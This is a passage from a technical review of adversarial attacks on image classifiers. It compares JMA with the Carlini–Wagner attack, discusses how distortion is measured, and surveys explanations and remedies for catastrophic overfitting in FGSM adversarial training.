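The phrase fits ViT-B/16 on VOC2012 and, more loosely, the two ECOC tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It does not fit the one-hot traffic-sign test, which Tondi and colleagues give as their example. It fits worst in the four tests at the bottom, where nearly every attack also succeeded with the small ε, so the added distortion only made the attacks faster.

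### Where the extra distortion comes from

The averages suggest an explanation. Suppose JMA makes u moves of length ε before its last full step. If they all point the same way, the squared distance the image moves is u²ε². If they are all at right angles to one another, Pythagoras' theorem gives uε², which is smaller by a factor of u. The table compares both values with the average squared length of the perturbations for ResNet-50 on VOC2012, assuming images of 224 by 224 pixels.

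| ε | Average updates, u | Moves in line, (uε)² | Moves at right angles, uε² | Reported squared length | Remainder after uε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26.50 | 1.76 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 15.96 | 2.55 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 6.84 | 11.70 | 1.71 | 2.11 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 5.84 | 34.11 | 5.84 | 6.02 | 0.18 |

The reported squared length is close to uε² plus a few tenths at every step size. The test with 2,000 ImageNet classes shows the same pattern, with remainders between 0.21 and 0.43. JMA's successive moves therefore seem to point in almost unrelated directions, and with ε = 1 they account for nearly all of the distortion. This would fit Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that the gradient changes by more than its own length along an attack's path. Other patterns could produce the same averages, but it would be easy to check by measuring the angle between successive moves.

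The same calculation may explain why ViT-B/16 on VOC2012 is an exception. With ε = 0.05, the attack needed an average of 20 updates, which add up to a distance of at most 1.0. But the perturbations had a root-mean-square length of 2.6, so the last full step, whose length ε doesn't set, probably covered most of the distance. On CIFAR-10, the distortion barely changed because the attack made few moves.

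InceptionV3 does not fit, because with ε = 1 the average squared length was at least 5.0, although the reported count implies only 0.42 updates. About five moves of length 1 would explain the distortion, and the count would allow that many if it left out the six search steps for this network. The running times would also make more sense, since the fixed time per image would fall from 5.3 to 1.2 seconds. This is only a conjecture, because Tondi and colleagues write that their counts include the search. If it is right, the earlier lower bound of 58% on InceptionV3's one-shot share does not hold.

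### What the final binary search can recover

In the printed algorithm, JMA's final search shortens only the last full step, so it cannot undo earlier moves.

How much the search shortens the step depends on the error in the linear prediction. In an exactly linear network, the full step ends on the decision boundary and any shorter step fails, so the search can't shorten it. If the outputs change r times as much as predicted throughout the step, the image crosses the boundary after 1/r of the step. The search then removes 20% of the step for r = 1.25 and half of it for r = 2.

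When several outputs have to cross their thresholds, the last one to cross determines how much the search can shorten the step. In the earlier example, the full step should raise two outputs by 1 each, exactly to their thresholds, but it raises them by 1.5 and 3. If both rise steadily, the second output crosses after a third of the step and the first after two thirds, so the search can remove only the last third.

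For ResNet-50 with ε = 1, the search can shorten the perturbation only slightly, because the earlier moves make up almost all of it. Searching back to the original image, as the paper's text describes, would shorten those moves too, but it would shrink the useful and wasted parts of the perturbation in the same proportion. To remove mainly the wasted part, the attacker has to keep improving the perturbation after the first success, as Croce and Hein's attack does.

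### Averages over successful attacks

Tondi and colleagues average the distortion over successful attacks only, which can make a better attack look worse. Suppose attack A succeeds on 80 of 100 images with a distortion of 1 each and fails on the other 20. Attack B succeeds on the same 80 with a distortion of 0.9 each, and on the other 20 with a distortion of 4 each. B does better on every image, but its average distortion is 1.52, compared with 1 for A.

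Tondi and colleagues point out this problem in the test with ten labels to change. There the Carlini–Wagner attack had a lower average distortion than JMA, but JMA succeeded on a further 16% of the images, which probably needed larger perturbations.

The same effect complicates comparisons between step sizes. On the one-hot traffic signs, the rise from 3.2 to 5.3 gray levels came with 17 percentage points more successes. If the original 81% kept the same distortion, the additional images could explain the whole increase only by averaging about 10.6 gray levels, over three times as much as the others. That is possible, but larger perturbations on the original images probably contributed too. ImageNet gives a cleaner comparison. JMA succeeded on every image with both ε = 0.2 and ε = 1, so the increase from 0.63 to 1.65 gray levels cannot come from a change in which images are counted.

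### Comparison with Carlini–Wagner

For each test, the table compares JMA at its smallest ε with the Carlini–Wagner setting that had the highest success rate. The ten-label test uses ε = 0.1 because JMA never succeeded at ε = 0.05. The VOC2012 tests use the multi-label version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Test | JMA: success, gray levels, seconds | Carlini–Wagner: success, gray levels, seconds |
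|---|---|---|
| One-hot, traffic signs | 81%, 3.2, 7.4 | 82%, 2.3, 1,885 |
| ECOC, traffic signs | 93%, 2.8, 18 | 31%, 2.7, 1,454 |
| ECOC, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 2.7, 3.1 | 99%, 3.2, 340 |
| ECOC, handwritten digits | 95%, 16, 197 | 52%, 24, 841 |
| ResNet-50, VOC2012, about two labels | 100%, 0.46, 2.9 | 58%, 1.4, 307 |
| ViT-B/16, VOC2012, about two labels | 99%, 1.7, 3.9 | 81%, 1.5, 997 |
| ResNet-50, VOC2012, ten labels | 94%, 1.8, 26 | 59%, 85, 1,154 |

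On the one-hot traffic signs, JMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack had almost the same success rate, so it is roughly fair to compare their distortions. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations were about 30% shorter but took 250 times as long to compute. Tondi and colleagues attribute JMA's larger distortion to its tendency to change all the outputs. This can't be the whole reason, because in a linear network JMA's full step would be the shortest possible with one-hot encoding too. A more important reason is probably that JMA stops soon after its first success, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack keeps minimizing the size of the perturbation.

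With ECOC, the plain Carlini–Wagner attack did badly on traffic signs. A version designed for ECOC matched JMA's 93% success rate, but its distortion was 3.5 gray levels, compared with 2.8 for JMA, and it took 127 times as long. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack was much closer to JMA than the paper's text suggests. The 49% success rate that Tondi and colleagues quote came from the attack's weakest setting. With more iterations it reached 99%, and its main disadvantage was the running time.

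The ten-label test shows that a success rate means little without the distortion. In one setting, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 37% of the images with a distortion of 5.7 gray levels. Another setting raised the success rate to 59%, but with a distortion of 85 gray levels, a third of the range from black to white, which ruins the picture. Tondi and colleagues ran the same test on ViT-B/16 and the CLIP classifier. In each of the four settings, they list identical Carlini–Wagner success rates, distortions and iteration counts for these two networks, and only the running times differ. At least one set of results is probably a copying error, so neither set is reliable evidence.

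### Curves instead of single points

Plotting success rate against distortion budget avoids both the arbitrary choice of setting and the averaging over successes. Each point is a share of all the attacked images, so failures lower the curve instead of being left out of an average. In the example with attacks A and B, B's curve reaches 80% at a budget of 0.9 and 100% at 4, while A's reaches 80% at a budget of 1 and stays there. B's curve is never below A's, so B correctly ranks higher.

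Reducing a curve to one number loses information, but the median distortion is a safer summary than the mean, which a few extreme images can dominate. Mura and colleagues use the median to tune their attack for this reason. If failures count as infinitely large perturbations, the median is 0.9 for B and 1 for A, so it also puts them in the right order.

Cinà and colleagues score an attack by its whole curve. They first take the smallest perturbation that any attack in a group found for each image, which gives the best curve the group can achieve. The score is the area under the attack's curve divided by the area under this best curve, up to the budget at which the best curve reaches 100%. In the example, B's curve is the best one and has an area of 2.48, while A's has an area of 2.40. A therefore scores 97%, losing 3% only because it needs a budget of 1 where B needs 0.9. A's failures on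 the other fifth of the images don't lower its score, because B succeeds on those images only at a budget of 4, where the measured area ends. An attack can thus score high despite failing on the hardest images, a failure that would be visible in its curve.

Comparing networks at a fixed budget can also mislead. Scionis and colleagues attacked two robust CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against maximum-norm perturbations and the other against three norms at once. At the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5, the first still classified 70.3% of the images correctly and the second 58.9%. At larger budgets the second was more accurate, and it was slightly more robust over the whole range of budgets. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks they compared, 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking as the Euclidean budget changed.

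A minimum-norm attack needs only one run to produce a whole curve of success rate against distortion. In tests by Mura and colleagues, that run took about 5 seconds. A fixed-budget attack took about 20 seconds to search for the smallest workable budget in five steps, and the fifth step brought no improvement.

JMA also gives one distance per successful image, so Tondi and colleagues could plot success rate against distortion for each ε without running new attacks. On the one-hot traffic signs, the curve for ε = 0.05 would probably rise sooner and level off at 81%, while the curve for ε = 0.6 would rise later and reach 98%. The better ε would depend on how much distortion is allowed. An attacker could get most of the benefit of both by starting with ε = 0.05 and using ε = 0.6 only on the images where that fails.

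## Can training make the single step fail, or make it reliable?

Training a network on FGSM examples can make the single FGSM step fail almost every time, while multi-step attacks still fool the network. Training can also keep the loss nearly linear around each image, and a single step then fools the network on most of the images where a stronger attack can.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In adversarial training, each batch of images goes through two stages. An attack perturbs the images to raise the loss, and then an update to the weights lowers the loss on the perturbed images. Ideally, the attack would find the worst perturbation within the budget B, so the goal is to

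minimize over the weights: the average of max L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ B.

No practical method finds the exact maximum of a deep network's loss within the perturbation budget. Training with seven-step PGD approximates it and takes eight forward and backward passes per batch, seven for the attack and one to update the weights. FGSM training takes only two. If the loss were linear within the budget, FGSM would find the exact maximum, and FGSM training would work just as well as PGD training.

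FGSM training often works for a while and then collapses. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. In one run reported in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), the network's accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to zero around the 23rd epoch, or pass through the training set, while its accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments in this section used CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet and a budget of 8 gray levels per pixel value.

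### A safe end point on a dangerous line

A one-variable example shows how a network can resist the long step but not a shorter one. An image moves along its FGSM direction, and t is the change to each pixel value in gray levels. As before, g(t) is a wrong class's logit minus the correct class's, so the network makes a mistake when g(t) is above zero. FGSM training uses only t = 8.

| Curve g(t) | Slope at 0 | g at 4 | g at 8 | Where the network is wrong |
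|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: −2 + 0.5t | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | beyond 4 |
| Flatter: −2 + 0.2t | 0.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 | nowhere up to 8 |
| Bent: −2 + 1.6t − 0.2t² | 1.6 | 1.2 | −2 | from 1.55 to 6.45 |

On both of the lower curves, the network no longer misclassifies the image at t = 8. The bent curve has the lower loss there, so FGSM training favors it. But the image is now easier to attack than before training, because an attacker succeeds by taking half the step.

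A step whose length comes from the score gap also does well on the bent curve. The full step is 2/1.6 = 1.25, slightly short of the boundary. DeepFool's second step reaches 1.53, and its 2% overshoot carries the image across. In this example, training stops the fixed-length step but not the minimum-norm attack.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, observed this kind of bending in a real network. They plotted the loss around a picture of a dog, with the FGSM direction as one axis. At first, the FGSM step did not change the network's decision. After the network trained on that FGSM example, it still classified the end point of the step correctly but misclassified a stretch between the original image and the end point. That stretch grew as training continued.

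To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues took the images that the network classified correctly both before and after the FGSM step and checked 100 points between the two versions of each. The share of images with a misclassified point rose above zero in the 22nd epoch, just when accuracy against PGD fell. It returned to zero between the 45th and 72nd epochs, while the network recovered, then rose again and stayed above zero. Networks trained with two-step PGD never made such mistakes. During the final collapse, the gradient became about six times as long (its squared length rose to about 35 times its earlier value), just as the bent curve starts out steeper than the line it replaces.

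In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. The network's accuracy dropped sharply for steps of 2 gray levels but stayed high for steps of 6. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) similarly describes training as lowering the loss near the edge of the budget while the loss inside may rise. In its experiments, training on images with large gradients was more likely to cause a collapse.

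Kim and colleagues' remedy is to keep the FGSM direction but choose the step length for each image. They test a few evenly spaced points along the step and train on the first one that the network gets wrong, which takes one gradient and a few extra forward passes. With three test points, the network had 32.3% accuracy against AutoAttack after 200 epochs, compared with zero for FGSM training with random starts. Training took 3.9 hours, compared with 3.2 for the random-start method. Seven-step PGD training reached 39.4% but took 11.1 hours. Choosing the length for each image therefore prevents the collapse, but the network remains less robust than one trained on perturbations from several gradients.

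### Random starts and shorter steps

The earliest popular remedy was a random start, as in Tramèr and colleagues' attack. Wong and colleagues changed every pixel value by a random amount within the budget before the gradient step, then clipped the total change to fit the budget. They thought this worked because training no longer concentrated on perturbations at the edge of the budget.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offered a simpler explanation, which is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. After a step of r times the budget, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

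B √(1/3 + r²/2 − r³/6).

The table combines this formula with the accuracies that Wong and colleagues measured.

| Start | Step, in gray levels | Perturbation, in gray levels | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | 8.0 | 0.00% |
| Random | 8 | 6.5 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 7.1 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | 8.0 | 0.00% |

A step of 16 pushes every pixel value to the edge of the budget wherever it starts. The perturbation then has its full length again, and training fails despite the random start.

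Two experiments by Andriushchenko and Flammarion support their explanation. They first shortened the plain FGSM step from 8 gray levels to 7, with no random start, and stopped training before any collapse. Accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. They also changed PGD training so that every pixel value moved by exactly 8 gray levels, never less. Accuracy stayed at about 50.5%, so training did not need varied perturbations as long as the attack found a good direction.

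*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that random starts help a network recover from a collapse that has already begun. In the main test, the researchers trained a network with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever it collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. This shows that recovering from collapses is enough for a network to end up robust, but not that random starts work by helping it recover.

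Random starts only delay the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6 gray levels to 9, but at 10 the accuracy against PGD was zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts postponed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. They may even do harm. On ImageNet with a budget of 6 gray levels, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a collapse after three epochs with random starts and none without, although they did not repeat the run.

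### Training for linearity

FGSM works as an attack when the gradient hardly changes within the budget, so a trainer can add a penalty for such changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, GradAlign, is

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. It is zero if the two gradients point the same way. During the collapse they recorded, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

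Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the cosine is at least 0.5 for a very wide network with one convolutional layer and random weights, so FGSM training starts well. They then trained a small network with only four filters until it collapsed, and found that one filter had become an edge detector with very large weights. Such a filter amplifies pixel noise, which switches many ReLUs on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

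With GradAlign, FGSM training stayed stable for budgets of up to 32 gray levels. It took about three times as long as plain FGSM training because the penalty contains a gradient that must itself be differentiated.

A straight loss can still be steep. The line −2 + 0.5t in the example is perfectly linear, and the attacker still succeeds at t = 8. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) therefore penalizes both curvature and slope. It defines the linearity error as

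γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇L(x)|,

where the maximum is over all perturbations in the budget. For any such perturbation,

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + |δᵀ∇L(x)| + γ.

The training loss is a weighted sum of the three terms on the right, with the slope measured at the perturbation where the linear prediction is worst. The network then trains on the unaltered images instead of adversarial examples, but searching for the worst perturbation takes several gradient steps. The researchers found that this required far fewer steps than ordinary adversarial training, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe the amount of computation as comparable to that of PGD training.

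A year earlier, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and two colleagues had proposed a curvature penalty in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2018). It compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance h away:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²,

where z is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction. Training can reduce this penalty by making the loss straighter or by shrinking both gradients, whereas GradAlign responds only to their directions. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, neither the curvature penalty nor the linearity penalty made networks more robust than standard adversarial training did.

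Later work reduced the computation that such penalties require. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) first replaces gradient alignment with a penalty on differences between logits, then finds that adding noise to the training images can replace that penalty too. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) keeps the linearity error but measures it only at a perturbation found in one step. In the bent example, one measurement at t = 8 is enough to expose the problem, because the tangent predicts a score of 10.8 there and the true score is −2.

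Li and Yu's results can also be used to estimate what share of AutoAttack's successes a single FGSM step could achieve. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent. The fifth column gives the estimate, which is the accuracy lost to FGSM divided by the accuracy lost to AutoAttack.

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | FGSM's share of AutoAttack's successes | Minutes per epoch |
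|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6 | 78.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12% | 1.3 |
| FGSM, random start | 78.0 | 50.8 | 45.1 | 41.5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.5 | 52.9 | 46.8 | 44.1 | 75% | 3.3 |
| Li and Yu's method | 79.4 | 55.4 | 49.6 | 44.3 | 68% | 1.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 78.0 | 50.1 | 43.9 | 43.4 | 81% | 5.4 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0 | 55.3 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 74% | 13.2 |

TRADES is a multi-step method that trains the network to give similar outputs before and after the attack. On all the networks that did not collapse, a single step succeeded on roughly 70% to 80% as many images as AutoAttack did. Adding an explicit penalty on nonlinearity didn't raise this share above what ordinary PGD training achieved. The training that made the single step reliable also made every attack succeed on fewer images than it would on an undefended network.

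### Drifting weights

Several recent papers look for causes of the collapse other than the shape of the loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the weights during FGSM training, saving the current weights and a running average of recent weights every 100 batches. Between two saves, the current network's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% against PGD.

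Pan then tested networks on the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, moving along this line destroyed 69% to 77% of the accuracy against PGD but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that the training loss barely pulls the weights back, so they drift.

The remedy is to check the accuracy against PGD after each epoch and reset the network to its averaged weights if that accuracy falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. Pan combined this rule with penalties on differences between the logits of unaltered and perturbed images. Two of four runs collapsed without the resets, and none collapsed with them. The average accuracy against AutoAttack with resets was 50.45%, compared with 50.10% for the best earlier fast method and 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights.

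The threshold strongly affects the final accuracy. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.94%. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse do not rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also fail for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, although Pan's main measurements of the drift come from that kind of training.

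### Perturbations that reveal the label

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern to some training images so that the network learns to associate it with a class. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. The network can then learn to classify FGSM examples from this information instead of learning to resist the perturbation.

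This would explain why Kim and colleagues' collapsed network classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly but only 84.5% of unaltered test images. The perturbation must have helped it with some images, which a bent loss surface alone does not explain.

To test their idea, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM directions for each class and discouraged perturbations from resembling it. With a budget of 16 gray levels, this prevented the collapse in every network and data set they tried. On CIFAR-10, the final accuracy against AutoAttack rose from zero to 14.8%. Another measurement fits the idea less well, because the perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse but overlapped almost completely afterward, when a label pattern should be strongest. They conclude that the pattern makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

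They also found a few unusually large weights in collapsed networks. A penalty that grows steeply for weights far from their layer's average size kept all three CIFAR-10 runs stable and gave a final accuracy of 15.7%. This agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that a single filter with large weights can cause a collapse.

The label explanation is harder to reconcile with Pan's. If the network gains by reading labels from perturbations, the training loss should fall toward the collapse and draw the weights there. Pan measured almost no change in the loss. One possible reason is that Pan used label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability well below 1. With ten classes and Pan's setting, the lowest possible loss is about 1.5, while random guessing gives 2.3. A change of 7.5% could then be almost a fifth of that range. Repeating the test without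 label smoothing would show whether the loss is really flat along the path to the collapse.

### Choosing the length from the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to training with perturbations of one fixed size and too little variety. Their method estimates the best step length from two gradients. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of length α. The slope of the loss along the step falls from ‖g‖₁ to pᵀg′. If it continues to fall at the same rate, it reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, at

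α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁).

On the bent curve, the slope is 1.6 at the start and −1.6 at t = 8. The ratio is −1, so the formula gives t = 8/2 = 4, exactly where the curve peaks.

The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass that updates the weights already computes nearly all of it. That pass comes too late to change the step for the current batch, so Teymourian and colleagues apply a running average to the next batch. They also replace α in the numerator with a constant and draw the step for each pixel value at random between zero and α*.

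The method helped most on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where its accuracy against AutoAttack was 35.5%, compared with 1.9% for each of two earlier fast methods. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 18.6%, compared with 17.2% for the better of those two. On CIFAR-10, it almost always used the longest allowed step, so adapting the length cannot have mattered much there.

Their own experiments suggest that the step's length matters more than its variety. On PathMNIST, removing the random choice of step for each pixel value lowered accuracy against ten-step PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%. Removing the computed length lowered it to 17.2%. The first result fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that variety is unnecessary, although the random start remained in both tests.

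### A bound on the loss

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change the loss. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits f, and its second derivative in any direction is at most ½. It follows that

L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + dᵀ∇L(f(x)) + ¼‖d‖₂², where d = f(x + δ) − f(x).

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the logits. Minimizing the right side during training lowers the loss on the unaltered image and penalizes changes in the logits. In You and Lee's experiments, this made networks trained with existing fast methods more robust and their loss surfaces smoother. One version of their method gradually replaces the bound with the ordinary loss during training, because the bound is pessimistic.

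However, the bound covers only the perturbation that the attack finds. If the logits are the same at both ends of the bent curve, d is zero and the bound equals the loss on the unaltered image, however much the logits change in between. The measured improvements must therefore come from the smoothing effect, not from a guarantee about the whole budget.

The results of these remedies also depend heavily on the training setup. With a budget of 16 gray levels, GradAlign collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found it stable at twice that budget. Kim and colleagues reported 32.3% accuracy against AutoAttack for their own method and 30.9% for GradAlign, but Li and Yu measured 32.2% for Kim and colleagues' method and 44.1% for GradAlign. Differences in training length or in the weight of the penalty could explain these conflicting results.

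### Testing a defended network

A failed single-step attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. Kim and colleagues' collapsed network classified 95.1% of the images correctly under FGSM but only 0.1% under 50-step PGD. It was also more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images, and a tester who sees that pattern should suspect a collapse.

Trying several shorter steps in the same direction is a quick check, since each step takes only one forward pass. This would expose the bent curve in the example, but it can't find adversarial examples in other directions.

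A few iterations may not be enough either. Pan found that after a collapse, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network. The choice of attack can also change which defense looks better. In Li and Yu's table, their method is 0.6 percentage points more accurate than TRADES against 50-step PGD but 2.1 points less accurate against AutoAttack.

If a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, that suggests the test is faulty. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this result among the signs of gradient masking. An iterative attack with the same perturbation budget could start with the one-step attack and keep that result unless it found a better one, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck or has a badly chosen step size, and the tester should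 fix it before reporting the network's robustness.
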